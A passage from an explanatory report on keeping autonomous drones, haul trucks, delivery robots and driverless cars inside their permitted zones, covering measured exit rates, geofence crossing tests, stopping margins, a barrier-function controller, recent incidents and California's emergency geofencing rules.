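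DCRO collected the number of flights and estimated the hours by assuming that a flight lasts 20 minutes on average. If the true average were ten minutes, the members' hours would be half as many. That would matter little for the conclusion, which rests on a gap of two orders of magnitude.

This rate is very uncertain because it rests on one event, as with the single exit from the Shanghai shop. The 95 per cent interval runs from about one flyaway in 56 million hours to one in 250,000. Even the highest rate in that range is 25 times lower than SORA's one in 10,000.

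The operators may have under-reported flyaways, because DCRO wanted a low number. At the rate assumed in SORA, they would have had about 141 flyaways in those hours, but they reported one. It is hard to believe that they left out 140, even with a shared interest in a low number. Under-reporting by a factor of five or ten is more plausible, and the true rate would then still be well below the assumed one.

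Self-selection is the stronger objection. The operators volunteered their data, and the paper defines professionals as companies with audited procedures and trained pilots and maintenance staff. A company that had lost several drones would have had less reason to send in its records and might no longer be in business, although the list does include three companies that have closed or stopped flying. DCRO withholds the figures for individual operators as commercially sensitive, though it offers them to regulators on request, so readers can't tell whether the 37 Dutch members or the four foreign companies flew most of the hours.

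Franken and colleagues also define a flyaway differently from SORA. They count a drone that leaves the operational volume through a loss of control and ends its flight outside. SORA's one in 10,000 covers only drones that also go past the buffer, so the Dutch count could include some milder cases. But the Dutch count leaves out every drone that strayed and came back under control. The members had no flyaways between 2011 and 2023, although according to the paper all of them lost control on numerous occasions. Franken and colleagues credit the pilots' training for the absence of flyaways. The association has no figures for how often members' drones left the volume and returned, so these recovered drones don't appear in any exit rate.

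The often-quoted "one exit in 100,000 hours" comes from DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones these operators fly. DJI issued statements on the probability that each of six commercial models or systems leaves its operational volume. The stated rates range from 0.7 to 3.2 exits per 100,000 flight hours, with a simple average of 1.75, or one exit in about 57,000 hours. The paper's summary rounds this to one in 100,000 and calls it a hundred times smaller than the assumed rate, but the average is about 57 times smaller.

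For one of the six, a drone that flies from an automatic dock, the paper gives the amount of flying behind the rate, but as 5.4 million flight hours in the table and 5.4 million flights in the discussion. If hours are right, DJI must have counted around 85 exits, a much firmer basis than a single flyaway. But if DJI relied on position logs from the drones, it would have missed exits by drones whose position estimate was wrong.

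Franken and colleagues checked the two datasets against each other using JARUS's assumption that one exit in ten becomes a flyaway. Applied to DJI's exit rate, this gave 1.75 flyaways per million hours, which they call very close to the operators' 1.4. Correcting the division lowers the operators' figure to 0.7. The two rates are still compatible, but the operators' rate is based on one event, so it would be compatible with many other rates too.

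The paper concludes that regulators should disregard the ground risk in the adjacent area for professional operators. At 0.7 flyaways per million hours, the operation would meet the safety target of less than one death per million hours even if every flyaway killed a person. At the upper end of the interval, about four per million, it would miss the target under that assumption, but most flyaways presumably hit nobody. The paper adds that a flight termination system can make a drone less safe, because it may trigger by mistake and bring down a healthy aircraft. That could be true, but the paper gives no count of such mistakes.

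### The regulators' side

EASA defends the higher figures by arguing that SORA has to work for a wide range of operations, so its assumptions should be "credible and conservative". It also argues that the safety record of the many drones in the open category does not automatically apply to the specific category, where the surroundings may be more dangerous. That second objection mostly does not apply to the Dutch operators' own hours, but it may apply to DJI's, since customers can fly some of the same models in either category.

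A permit system also has to decide about people with no record. SORA's low level tolerates at most one exit in 1,000 hours, and that limit applies equally to a company with a new design and 50 hours of flying and to one with a decade of audited work. The SORA limit and the Dutch figure can therefore both be right. The Dutch data make it very unlikely that experienced professionals with mature drones lose one as often as once every 10,000 hours, but they provide little evidence about newcomers. They do support letting an operator with a long record claim credit for it.

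EASA does not seem to have answered the paper directly. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), published some months later, reports 855 comments on the draft from national authorities, manufacturers and operators. Most asked for clearer wording on who supplies which evidence. Some proposed improvements to SORA itself, but the majority wanted Europe to stay in line with JARUS, and EASA left the proposed improvements to JARUS's work on SORA 3.0. Industry already takes part in JARUS, whose list of contributors to version 2.5 includes three people from DJI.

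Regulators have made some concessions on how often strict containment applies, but these do not change the assumed exit rate. CAA Norway conceded that the older SORA demanded enhanced containment in some situations where the risk did not justify it, and issued an alternative that requires it under different conditions. EASA also acknowledges that version 2.0 was in some cases more conservative than 2.5, particularly on containment.

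The Dutch paper also calls for compulsory, uniform safety statistics across the EU, with agreed definitions of a flyaway and a crash, and objects that no national authority has collected such data. EASA now plans to gather usage and occurrence data from operators to monitor the new rules. If it gets both, it will be able to calculate the number of exits per hour of operation from a group of operators that is not self-selected.

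### Haul trucks at one mine

The nearest thing to a rate for ground machines comes from mining. Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of recorded incidents with the experiences of mineworkers who dealt with the trucks. Pascoe and the two thesis supervisors, McGough and Jansz, later published the incident counts in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (*World Safety Journal*, 2022). They don't name the mine, but *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) identifies it as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia.

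The data cover the financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine moved from drivers to driverless trucks. The company's database had no useful categories for incident types, so Pascoe read and coded 1,223 reports by hand. Of these, 998 involved a haul truck, 566 with a driver and 432 without. The first search missed incidents that Pascoe already knew about because it covered only health and safety. Staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under "financial" impact, presumably because there was no driver who could be hurt.

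Lane breaches, in which a truck drifted out of its assigned path, were the mine's largest category of driverless truck incidents, with 190 or 44 per cent of the total. The control system gives each truck exclusive permission for a stretch of road, so leaving the lane is strictly speaking an excursion, even though these trucks were still deep inside the mine. In drone terms, this is more like entering the contingency volume than leaving the operational volume.

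Wet and slippery roads were the most common hazard across all the driverless incidents. Unlike human drivers, the trucks could not see that a road was wet, so they depended on people to set a lower speed limit for the affected stretch. Loss of the radio network was another hazard because it made a truck stop immediately, which Pascoe and colleagues found frequently caused a lane breach. In the early stages, trucks also braked abruptly from 60 km/h on reaching a 20 km/h zone, or slid when they suddenly detected an object, which might have been a tumbleweed.

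In several of these cases, the response meant to make the truck safe took it out of its lane. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce a report from February 2016 of a truck that lost traction on a freshly watered road. It left its lane, corrected itself and stayed inside for about 45 metres. Then a stop command activated, and the truck slid another 20 metres and came to rest about four metres outside its lane. A truck this size needs time and distance to reach its safe state, and on a wet slope it may leave its lane first.

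The article gives no rate for lane breaches, but its other figures allow an estimate. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours driven, so 432 incidents correspond to roughly 500,000 hours. The 190 lane breaches therefore work out to about 380 per million hours, or one every 2,600 hours. A robot working around the clock at that rate would leave its lane about three times a year. The truck rate is about twenty times the one DJI reports for its drones, though a road lane leaves far less room for error than a drone's contingency volume.

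The calculation is unreliable because the article's figures conflict. The article gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for all trucks, with and without drivers, but its chart of yearly rates for the site runs from 51 to 858, and an average can't be higher than the highest yearly rate. If the chart is right, the trucks drove more hours than the average implies, and the true rate of lane breaches was probably lower. The chart also shows a fall of more than 90 per cent from the first year to the last, so a single average may not describe any one year well.

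Trucks with drivers had a similar overall rate, 968 incidents per million hours, but no category for lane breaches. The closest categories were slides, with 20 incidents, and collisions with road dividers, with 54. Drivers must sometimes have drifted over the line, but a driver who strays half a metre out and back leaves nothing to report, whereas the control system constantly compares a driverless truck's position with its lane. This difference in monitoring makes driverless trucks look worse in the comparison.

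### Other ground machines

In a project funded by the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incidents with automated mining equipment and found detailed descriptions only in Australia. Western Australia's public database yielded 61 incidents between January 2010 and May 2021, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drill rigs. Only ten of the incidents involved trucks losing traction. The Jimblebar mine alone recorded 190 lane breaches in less than half that time, because its own records include many events too minor for the regulator. The database lists no operating hours, so a rate can't be calculated from it.

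In a clear containment failure in May 2018, staff at an open pit made an error when they updated the virtual boundary of an autonomous drill rig so that it could move to another part of the site. The rig drove through a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it behind a crewed drill and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres away. The rig had presumably stayed inside the incorrect boundary, so its software would not have detected an exit.

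Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 US mine injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020 for signs of automation. The search flagged 76 cases, none of which involved automated mining equipment. This may be because American mines had few such machines at the time. In 2022, Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 autonomous haul trucks.

Mining companies have the operating hours needed to calculate exit rates. Rio Tinto reported 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its crewed sites. These figures cover only near misses between vehicles, so they would not include a truck that left its lane on an empty road. There appears to be no public exit rate, assumed or measured, for pavement delivery robots, warehouse vehicles or robot mowers.

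## How does a robot know where its zone ends?

Nobody can count or prevent exits unless the robot or the site can detect where the zone ends. For ground robots, the edge is usually a buried wire, a line of satellite coordinates or a line on the robot's map. Boundaries set by coordinates or a map fail when the robot's position estimate is wrong, but the wire still works.

### Wires, satellites and maps

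A boundary wire is a loop of cable around the permitted area, most often a lawn. A base station sends a weak pulsed current through the loop, and coils in a robot mower pick up the magnetic field. The field points in opposite directions inside and outside the loop, so the mower can tell which side it is on without knowing where on the lawn it is. If the cable is cut, the signal disappears, and a sensibly designed mower stops.

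A mower can slide over the boundary wire on a wet slope, and a second loop next door may interfere with the signal. Moving the boundary means moving the wire. For the inspection robot, the larger problem is the gate, because the loop would run across the gateway and the robot's software would have to ignore the signal there at certain times. A fault in that software could let the robot out even with the wire intact.

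A satellite receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from several satellites. The result can be metres off when few satellites are in view or when signals bounce off walls and metal. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety monitor for a large research helicopter drone owned by the German Aerospace Center. On one mission, the drone's path crossed its virtual fence several times, and the paper gives a flawed position estimate as a possible reason. The team also pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, and its receiver's speed readings were off by up to 1.5 metres per second, mainly because signals bounced off the enclosure. A robot patrolling past steel storage tanks could have the same errors.

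The proposed remedy is a monitor that compares sensors. It raises a warning when the satellite receiver reports too few satellites or too few updates, and an alarm when the satellite position differs by more than half a metre from one calculated from the accelerometer. The accelerometer check catches sudden jumps better than errors that build up slowly. In the paper's example, the software adds up accelerations from the start of the mission, so a constant error of 0.01 m/s² puts the calculated position off by half a metre after ten seconds. Without frequent corrections, the check would soon raise alarms about a receiver that is working properly.

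An attacker can also fake satellite signals. *PCARNN–DCBF* (Yu and Scheidegger, 2025), a study of virtual fences for cars, lists this as a cause of breaches.

Indoors and in built-up yards, many robots find their position by matching sensor readings to a stored map. Staff can then mark keep-in areas on the map, which a robot must not leave, and keep-out areas, which it must not enter, such as a loading bay in the middle of the yard. A route planner can enforce both by giving forbidden map cells a penalty so high that no route crosses them. This controls only the planned route, so a robot that skids on ice can still cross a boundary.

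Using a map introduces other errors. In a row of identical tanks, a robot may match its surroundings to the wrong tank, which shifts every boundary on the map by the distance between the two tanks. Staff may also draw a boundary in the wrong place, as happened with the Australian drill rig.

### The crossing test

Software also needs a rule for deciding when the robot has crossed the boundary. A common one draws a straight line from the robot's last position to its current one and checks whether that line crosses any segment of the fence. Baumeister and colleagues built this test for their drone, whose fence has twelve sides. A separate chip checks all twelve at once, so the test takes no computing time from the flight software. The chip gets its position data from the drone's own sensors, so it would miss an exit if those sensors were wrong but agreed with each other.

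Call the fence segment AB and the robot's step PQ. The step crosses the segment if P and Q lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the line through P and Q. The sign of this expression gives the side on which P lies:

side(P) = (Bx − Ax)(Py − Ay) − (By − Ay)(Px − Ax)

Suppose the fence runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0), in metres, and the robot moves from (4, 0.3) to (4.2, −0.3). The expression gives +3 for the old position and −3 for the new one, so the robot has changed sides. The same calculation for the two ends of the fence, measured against the robot's step, gives −2.46 and +3.54. These signs differ, so the robot crossed between the ends. If the fence had stopped at (3, 0), both values would have been negative, and the robot would have passed beyond the end of the fence without crossing it.

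A simpler check looks only at whether the robot's current position is inside the fence. It misses a robot that leaves and returns between two updates, for example by cutting across the inner corner of an L-shaped yard. The crossing test detects this if updates are frequent enough for a straight line between the two positions to approximate the robot's path. It also identifies which segment of the fence the robot crossed, so software can treat the gate differently from the rest.

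The crossing test also fails when a robot restarts outside the fence. The robot then has no last position, so the test finds no crossing, whereas the simpler check would report the robot as outside. Using both adds almost no work.

Neither check can distinguish a robot's movement from a jump in its estimated position. If the satellite position jumps four metres over the fence and back, the test records two crossings even though the robot never left. To avoid false alarms, a designer may require several readings in a row on the far side. At ten readings a second, waiting for five takes half a second, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres.

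### The margin inside the line

The crossing test reports an exit only after it has happened, so a robot that should stop at the line has to react before it gets there. Let v be the robot's speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and e the largest likely position error. During the reaction time the robot covers v × t. Braking from v to zero then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the robot covers another v²/(2a). Finally, the robot may be closer to the line than its estimate by as much as e. The margin is the sum:

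margin = v × t + v² / (2a) + e

A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 1 m/s², travels 0.75 metres before it starts to brake and another 1.125 metres before it stops. Adding a position error of 0.3 metres gives a margin of about 2.2 metres. This margin lies inside the boundary, unlike the ground risk buffer in the drone rules, which lies outside it.

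| Situation | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.75 m | 1.13 m | 0.3 m | 2.2 m |
| Position error of 3 m | 0.75 m | 1.13 m | 3 m | 4.9 m |
| Twice the speed (3 m/s) | 1.5 m | 4.5 m | 0.3 m | 6.3 m |
| Half the braking rate (0.5 m/s²) | 0.75 m | 2.25 m | 0.3 m | 3.3 m |
| A remote operator who takes 10 s to react | 15 m | 1.13 m | 0.3 m | 16.4 m |

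Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The braking rate can halve even on an ordinary surface, since a 5 per cent downhill slope alone reduces it by about 0.5 m/s². The robot should do the stopping itself because many yards cannot spare the 16-metre margin in the last row.

The position error is the hardest term to set. The average error is too small, because the actual error will regularly exceed it. If designers allow for 0.3 metres and the receiver is three metres off in the wrong direction, the robot is already 0.8 metres past the line when it starts to react, and it stops 2.7 metres outside. The robot would record a normal stop just inside the line.

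Allowing for the full three metres is safer but leaves the robot less room to work. In a yard 20 metres wide, margins of 2.2 metres on each side leave a strip of about 16 metres, and margins of 4.9 metres leave about 10. The formula also treats the robot as a point. If the robot is a metre long and measures its position at its centre, the margin has to grow by half a metre to keep its front inside the zone.

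### A controller that steps in only near the line

A margin calculated for top speed is larger than a slow robot needs. At 0.3 metres per second, the inspection robot needs only about half a metre. Yu and Scheidegger designed a controller, PCARNN-DCBF, that continuously recalculates the danger and intervenes only when a crossing is near. It combines a model that predicts how the vehicle will move with a rule about how fast it may approach the fence.

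The prediction starts from the bicycle model, which treats a car as though it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. It is quick to calculate but ignores effects such as the shift of weight between wheels, which matter in fast or sharp manoeuvres. A small neural network, with between about 50,000 and 150,000 adjustable numbers, learns corrections from simulated driving. Its design keeps the effect of a command proportional to the size of the command:

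change in motion = f(state) + g(state) × command

Here f describes what the vehicle would do without any command, and g describes how strongly steering and braking change that. The network corrects both terms. Because of the proportional form, the controller can find the smallest sufficient correction by solving a small, standard optimisation problem while the car is moving.

The rule about approaching the fence is the barrier function. It uses the distance to the nearest part of the fence, which counts as positive inside and negative outside. The controller predicts where the current command will take the vehicle in 0.3 seconds, and it requires the distance left at that moment to be at least a set share of the distance now. With the default setting the share is 60 per cent. A car five metres from the fence must still be three metres away after 0.3 seconds, so it may approach at up to 6.7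 metres per second. A car one metre away may approach at only 1.3 metres per second. (These figures leave out a minimum target distance that the controller also applies.)

If the prediction satisfies the rule, the controller changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for steering and braking that satisfy the rule while staying as close as possible to the original command. If it can't find any, it brakes as hard as possible. The optimisation may also accept a command that falls short of the rule, at a heavy penalty.

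Yu and Scheidegger tested the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, on models of an electric Audi e-tron and a Lincoln MKZ, which they treat as a petrol car. The Audi had 397 test scenarios, 145 of them unsafe, and the Lincoln had 258, 98 of them unsafe. As baselines, they ran the same barrier rule with four other vehicle models: two versions of the bicycle model without learning, a neural network that learns the whole motion, and a bicycle model with a learned correction that does not keep commands proportional.

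The main measure is the containment F1 score. An ordinary F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the controller misses dangerous cases or steps in needlessly. The containment version multiplies this score by the share of justified interventions after which the vehicle stayed inside. Suppose a controller reacts to 95 of 100 dangerous cases, steps in needlessly ten times, and fails to hold the vehicle in three of the 95. Its ordinary F1 score is 0.93 and its containment F1 score is 0.90. The other two measures are the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases in which the controller stepped in, and the median of the closest distance to the fence in each run. A small positive distance is best because the vehicle stayed inside and the controller did not step in too early.

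The paper counts a crossing as a "containment failure" only if the controller intervened and the vehicle crossed anyway. If the controller never reacted, it counts the crossing as a missed detection. Under the wider definition used for the inspection robot, both are containment failures.

| Vehicle model | Audi: containment score | Audi: false positives | Audi: closest distance | Lincoln: containment score | Lincoln: false positives | Lincoln: closest distance |
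|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCARNN (best version) | 0.935 | 6.6% | 0.47 m | 0.922 | 5.0% | 0.36 m |
| Bicycle model | 0.850 | 7.7% | 0.62 m | 0.832 | 4.4% | 0.46 m |
| Bicycle model with Ackermann steering | 0.896 | 12.0% | 1.08 m | 0.905 | 8.8% | 1.00 m |
| Bicycle model with unrestricted correction | 0.913 | 6.0% | 0.49 m | 0.748 | 6.2% | 0.34 m |
| Network that learns the whole motion | 0.910 | 7.7% | 0.73 m | 0.771 | 5.6% | 0.36 m |

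The new model had the best containment score on both cars, but it led the next best by only about two hundredths. The table compares the best-scoring version of each model, so tuning could explain part of that small gap. The new model's consistency across the two cars is more convincing, because the two learned baselines came close on the Audi but did badly on the Lincoln.

Being allowed to steer mattered more than the choice of model. With braking alone, the best score was about 0.80 on either car, presumably because some vehicles were moving too fast to stop in the space left but could still have turned away. Steering would probably add much less for a slow yard robot that can stop within two metres.

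The barrier rule's setting also had a large effect. On the Audi, letting the car use up 60 per cent of its distance in 0.3 seconds, instead of 45 per cent, cut the containment score from 0.935 to 0.803 and the median closest distance from 47 centimetres to 12. The paper describes such high settings as over-constrained, but its formula and these figures suggest that they constrain the car less, because they let it get closer before the controller acts.

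The controller was tested in simulation, with a fixed fence and no moving obstacles. Yu and Scheidegger leave errors in the position estimate to future work, along with tests of a real car on slippery winter roads. The controller may therefore save most of the space that a fixed margin wastes on braking, but it still needs an extra margin for position error.

### What the farm standard covers

ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), part 3 of ISO 18497, sets out design principles for systems that keep farm machines from leaving their zone. These systems may rely on the machine's own sensing, on supervision or on something else, and the boundary may be a natural one, such as a ditch.

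The standard's design principles cover boundary detection, operational limits, monitoring, and faults and failures, so a manufacturer has to address both how the boundary system works and what happens when it breaks. It also covers labelling and the information supplied with the machine, including safe working practices and the risks that remain despite the manufacturer's safety measures.

The standard does not set a margin or a maximum exit rate like those drone operators have to meet. It also excludes detailed requirements for design and testing, and a separate part of ISO 18497 covers verification. An annex compares the standard with the essential requirements of the EU's older machinery directive. It lists reliable control systems and power failure as covered, and stopping and uncontrolled movements as not covered. A tractor maker therefore has to show by other means that the machine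 can stop before it reaches the field boundary.

The standard excludes forestry, work on public roads and machines built before its publication. It also does not cover the zone itself, so a tractor could meet every principle and still drive into a neighbour's field if someone had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

### Boundaries that the map lacks

A virtual fence is useful only if it matches the boundaries that matter at the site. A robot may have no record of police tape, a street market or a new junction in a mine, though all are real boundaries for the people there. Its software may also contain a boundary that doesn't exist for them.

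*Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart*, a report by Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes an accident at an open-pit mine. On a night shift, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked them on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver tried to get out of the way when the truck's path became clear, but the two collided. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

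The truck was where the control system had sent it, so this was not an excursion. It was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time after detecting the cart. Assuming a braking rate of 2 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, a vehicle at that speed needs about 36 metres to stop. The water cart had a screen showing the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of the route. WorkSafe WA blames inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system. A sign at the junction might have prevented the collision if someone had been required to put it up before the road was activated in the software.

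On Sunday 20 September 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Denver did not act on a road closure and drove through a street market while traders were setting up (date from TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market*, 2026). Denver7's *Waymo caught on video driving through South Pearl Farmers Market during setup* reports that the organisers had barricades and staff at the entrance but also had to let authorised vehicles in. Boston 25 News' *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026) adds that a "Road Closed" sign stood on one side of the street and that the other side was open for traders. The car followed a trader past the sign.

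The car was good at avoiding people. The Daily Beast's *Vendors Stunned as Driverless Waymo Goes Rogue at Market* reports that it drove slowly, stopped when people were near and moved in the same direction as the traders' traffic. Staff walked ahead of it to warn others, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's published statements don't explain whether its software detected the sign, but a human driver would probably have understood that the gap was for traders. The robot vacuum in Pori probably left through an open door in much the same way.

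This closure was predictable. CBS News' *Waymo drives through farmers' market in Denver* quotes the city as saying that barricades go up on South Pearl Street every Sunday during the market. Waymo had started its Denver service on 1 September, so this was its third Sunday there, and the map could have included a weekly keep-out area. Waymo told The Denver Post that the car was already on its way to an address on South Pearl Street when the setup began. If so, checking for closures only when choosing a route would have been too early to catch this one, and the car needed a boundary that could take effect during the trip.

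### Police tape

On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were dealing with a weapons incident at a house when a DoorDash delivery robot arrived. The robot, a Dot, is made for roads and bike lanes and has a top speed of 32 km/h. Geo News (2026) reports that it drove through the scene despite officers' warnings to turn back. The police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away in a truck. According to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí! Un robot que hace delivery*, the robot stood near the house while police set off a stun grenade at a window and a man came out with his hands behind his head.

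DoorDash replied that the robot had behaved as intended by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene, and told The Independent that it was still investigating. Prada (2026), in the headline of *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, describes the robot as refusing to leave, but no report suggests that Dot could respond to spoken orders. Both accounts may be accurate. Dot may have entered the scene because it had no record of a boundary there, then stopped because people or vehicles were in the way.

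The company's defence is reasonable on collisions but weak on containment, because the robot stopped inside the area that the police wanted empty. Halting is the usual safe state for a small robot, but in Chandler it left the robot in the middle of an armed operation until a technician could fetch it.

A similar incident in Los Angeles in 2022 had a different cause. Police had taped off streets around Hollywood High School because of a suspected shooting, and a video showed a Serve Robotics pavement robot rolling through the scene. TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have* (2022) explains that a remote operator was driving. Serve's policy required a person to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection. The operator paused at the tape but drove on after bystanders lifted it and seemed to wave the robot through.

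Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the robot would never have crossed by itself. The incident can't confirm that, since a person was in control, but it does show that a remote operator can override a boundary the robot might have kept to, and that someone on the pavement can persuade the operator to do so. Kashani planned new rules for operators when people wave a robot through a barricade, software that recognises police and reminds the operator of the law, and an arrangement for police to send robots up-to-date information about incidents.

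La Nación attributes the same incident to the robot failing to recognise police tape, whereas the company attributes it to a human decision. The article also reports, citing Futurism, that two Serve robots drove into another police incident in early 2026, while officers were detaining a man who seemed to be in a mental health crisis. It does not establish whether an operator was driving that time.

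### Boundaries that police can send

California now has the kind of channel Kashani wanted, but for driverless cars. Under a state law passed in 2024, emergency officials have been able since 1 July 2026 to send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that marks out an area to avoid. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, explains that the manufacturer must then, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave the area and stay out of it. The official sets how long the avoidance area lasts and can extend it, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles explains its new rules. The department first proposed a broader duty but narrowed it after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law.

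The company must give the instruction within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave. A car moving at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so an official who wants to keep a scene clear has to send the message early or draw the area larger than the scene. In the first minutes of an incident, keeping cars out still depends on tape and officers on the street.

The California system would probably not have helped with the three incidents on city streets, even if it had existed in all three places. A street market is not an emergency, and its organisers are not emergency officials. The rules are written for motor vehicles on public roads, and the Los Angeles robot was using the pavement. The Chandler case fits best because Dot travels on roads, but the police would have needed to send the message before the robot arrived.

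If a car is already inside the area when the message arrives, its software must let it cross the new line to leave but not to enter, which is harder than enforcing an ordinary fence. Stopping, the usual response to a predicted breach, would keep the car where the police don't want it. But driving out past officers with drawn weapons may be more dangerous than standing still, and someone on the scene may be better able than the software to decide. California's rules require a voice link for this purpose. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that companies must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

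A channel that can move a car's boundary is also a target for attackers, since a false message could clear a street of cars or send cars into it. Yu and Scheidegger recommend that outside services send only boundaries or stop requests, that the vehicle check these before acting on them, and that only an on-board safety controller operate the brakes and steering. The right to edit a boundary is a permission, like the right to pass a gate.

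California also regulates the permanent edge of the zone. The California DMV's adopted rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to name the area and conditions for which it designed its cars, and to certify that the cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside that domain. This wording is stricter than that of the drone rules, which accept a small rate of exits, but the manufacturer certifies a design and does not have to report a measured exit rate in the certificate.

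The regulator can shrink the area too. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists a new power to restrict a company's operations when public safety requires it. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 17 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Such an order changes the legal operating zone at once, but each car stays off the freeway only if the company has updated the car's software.

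Enforcement is still uneven. In Colorado, police told reporters after the Denver incident that state law gave them no way to cite a car without a driver. California police can now send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, and companies can face penalties for driving through active emergency zones. Some of the 2026 rules took effect immediately, and the department is phasing in others. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). On 30 September, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which requires companies to have local technicians who can go to the scene and allows local penalties for blocking emergency operations.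 The technicians would shorten the wait to move a stranded car. Most of the law's requirements start on 1 July 2028.

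## How is a robot allowed through a gate?

A working robot usually needs a way through the boundary around it. The inspection robot in the example yard visits the storage tanks twice a day, so four times a day something has to open the gate and move the virtual fence out of the way, then close the gate and restore the fence. In Perm, according to the company, a robot got into the street because one engineer forgot to shut a gate.

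### One passage, step by step

Suppose a small computer beside the yard gate, called the gate controller, stores the list of permissions and drives the gate motor. It runs separately from the robot's navigation software.

The robot stops about 2.2 metres inside the gate, the margin it needs at full speed, and requests passage by sending its identity, its task and its direction of travel. If the network is down, the request doesn't arrive and the robot waits. A robot can also send a request that no person planned. The cleaning robot in Shanghai may have left the shop to look for an empty bin, and a robot doing that here would send a well-formed request. A request alone should therefore not be enough to open the gate.

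The controller checks the request against its own record, starting with the robot's identity. Anyone can copy a robot's name, so the robot should prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, much as a bank card does. The controller then checks the task, time and route. The most common weakness here is probably a permission that never expires. A robot that needs an hour outside each day needs permission for only seven hours a week, but a permanent permission is valid for all 168. Permanent permissions are easy to create by accident, because someone sets one up for a test and then forgets it.

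If everything matches, the gate and the virtual fence both open. The fence should open only for this robot, and only along the segment that crosses the gateway. If the gate opens but the fence doesn't, this robot can't leave, but another might. If the fence opens but the gate jams, the robot can leave once somebody frees the gate by hand, possibly hours later. Both the gate and the fence need a timeout that closes them again.

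To get through the gate, the robot then has to drive about 4.2 metres, made up of 2.2 metres to the line, one metre for its own length and about one more to clear the gate. This takes seven seconds at 0.6 metres per second. If the gate needs ten seconds to open and ten to shut, it is unlatched for 27 seconds. Another robot moving at 1.2 metres per second can cover 32 metres in that time, so the others in the yard should stand still until the gate has closed.

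A person, a dog or a second robot may follow a robot through the gate. Two light beams set slightly apart across the gateway show which way something is moving by the order in which it breaks them. A one-metre robot moving at 0.6 metres per second breaks a beam for about 1.7 seconds, so a four-second break means that something else followed close behind or that the robot got stuck. The beams also confirm the passage without relying on the robot's own position estimate, which may be wrong.

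Drivers can make the same mistake as a following robot. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a night shift on which ordinary haul trucks were moving a stockpile through a single-lane controlled area. An empty truck came through, and supervisors in a light vehicle took this to mean that they could go in for a brief inspection, although it did not show whether another truck was coming. They did not follow the entry process, and a loaded truck moving at about 20 km/h collided with them as they were leaving.

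The gate then has to shut, and a switch on the latch should confirm that it has, because the motor can finish its run even if a stone in the track has kept the gate from closing. Powered gates commonly reopen when they hit something, since it might be a person, so a branch in the gateway can keep one open for hours. If the gate doesn't shut, the system should raise an alarm and halt the robots in the yard.

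The robot's four daily passages leave the gate unlatched for a total of 108 seconds. If somebody leaves it open for an hour, the yard is exposed for 33 times as long. An alarm for an open gate probably improves containment more than any refinement to how the robot passes through.

The privilege ends when the robot is back inside and the gate has shut behind it. A failure to return is the hardest failure to detect at the gate, because nothing happens there. Only a timer can detect it, so the permission must include a return deadline.

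### A permission for one trip

A record for the morning inspection might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot | Inspection robot 1, identified by its hardware key |
| Task | Photograph the gauges on six tanks |
| Route | The gateway and the strip along the tanks, never within 10 metres of the road |
| Departure | Monday 7 December 2026, between 10:00 and 10:15 |
| Conditions | Nobody signed in at the tanks; other robots halted; battery above 50 per cent; no storm warning; network working |
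| Checkpoints | A tank every 4 minutes |
| Return | Within 30 minutes of leaving |
| Expiry | On return, or at 11:00 |
| Uses | One exit and one return |
| Approval | Shift supervisor; any control room operator can cancel |

The return time depends on how long the work takes. The robot drives 600 metres, which takes a little over eight minutes at 1.2 metres per second, and spends two minutes at each tank. That makes about 20 minutes, and the return time allows ten more as slack.

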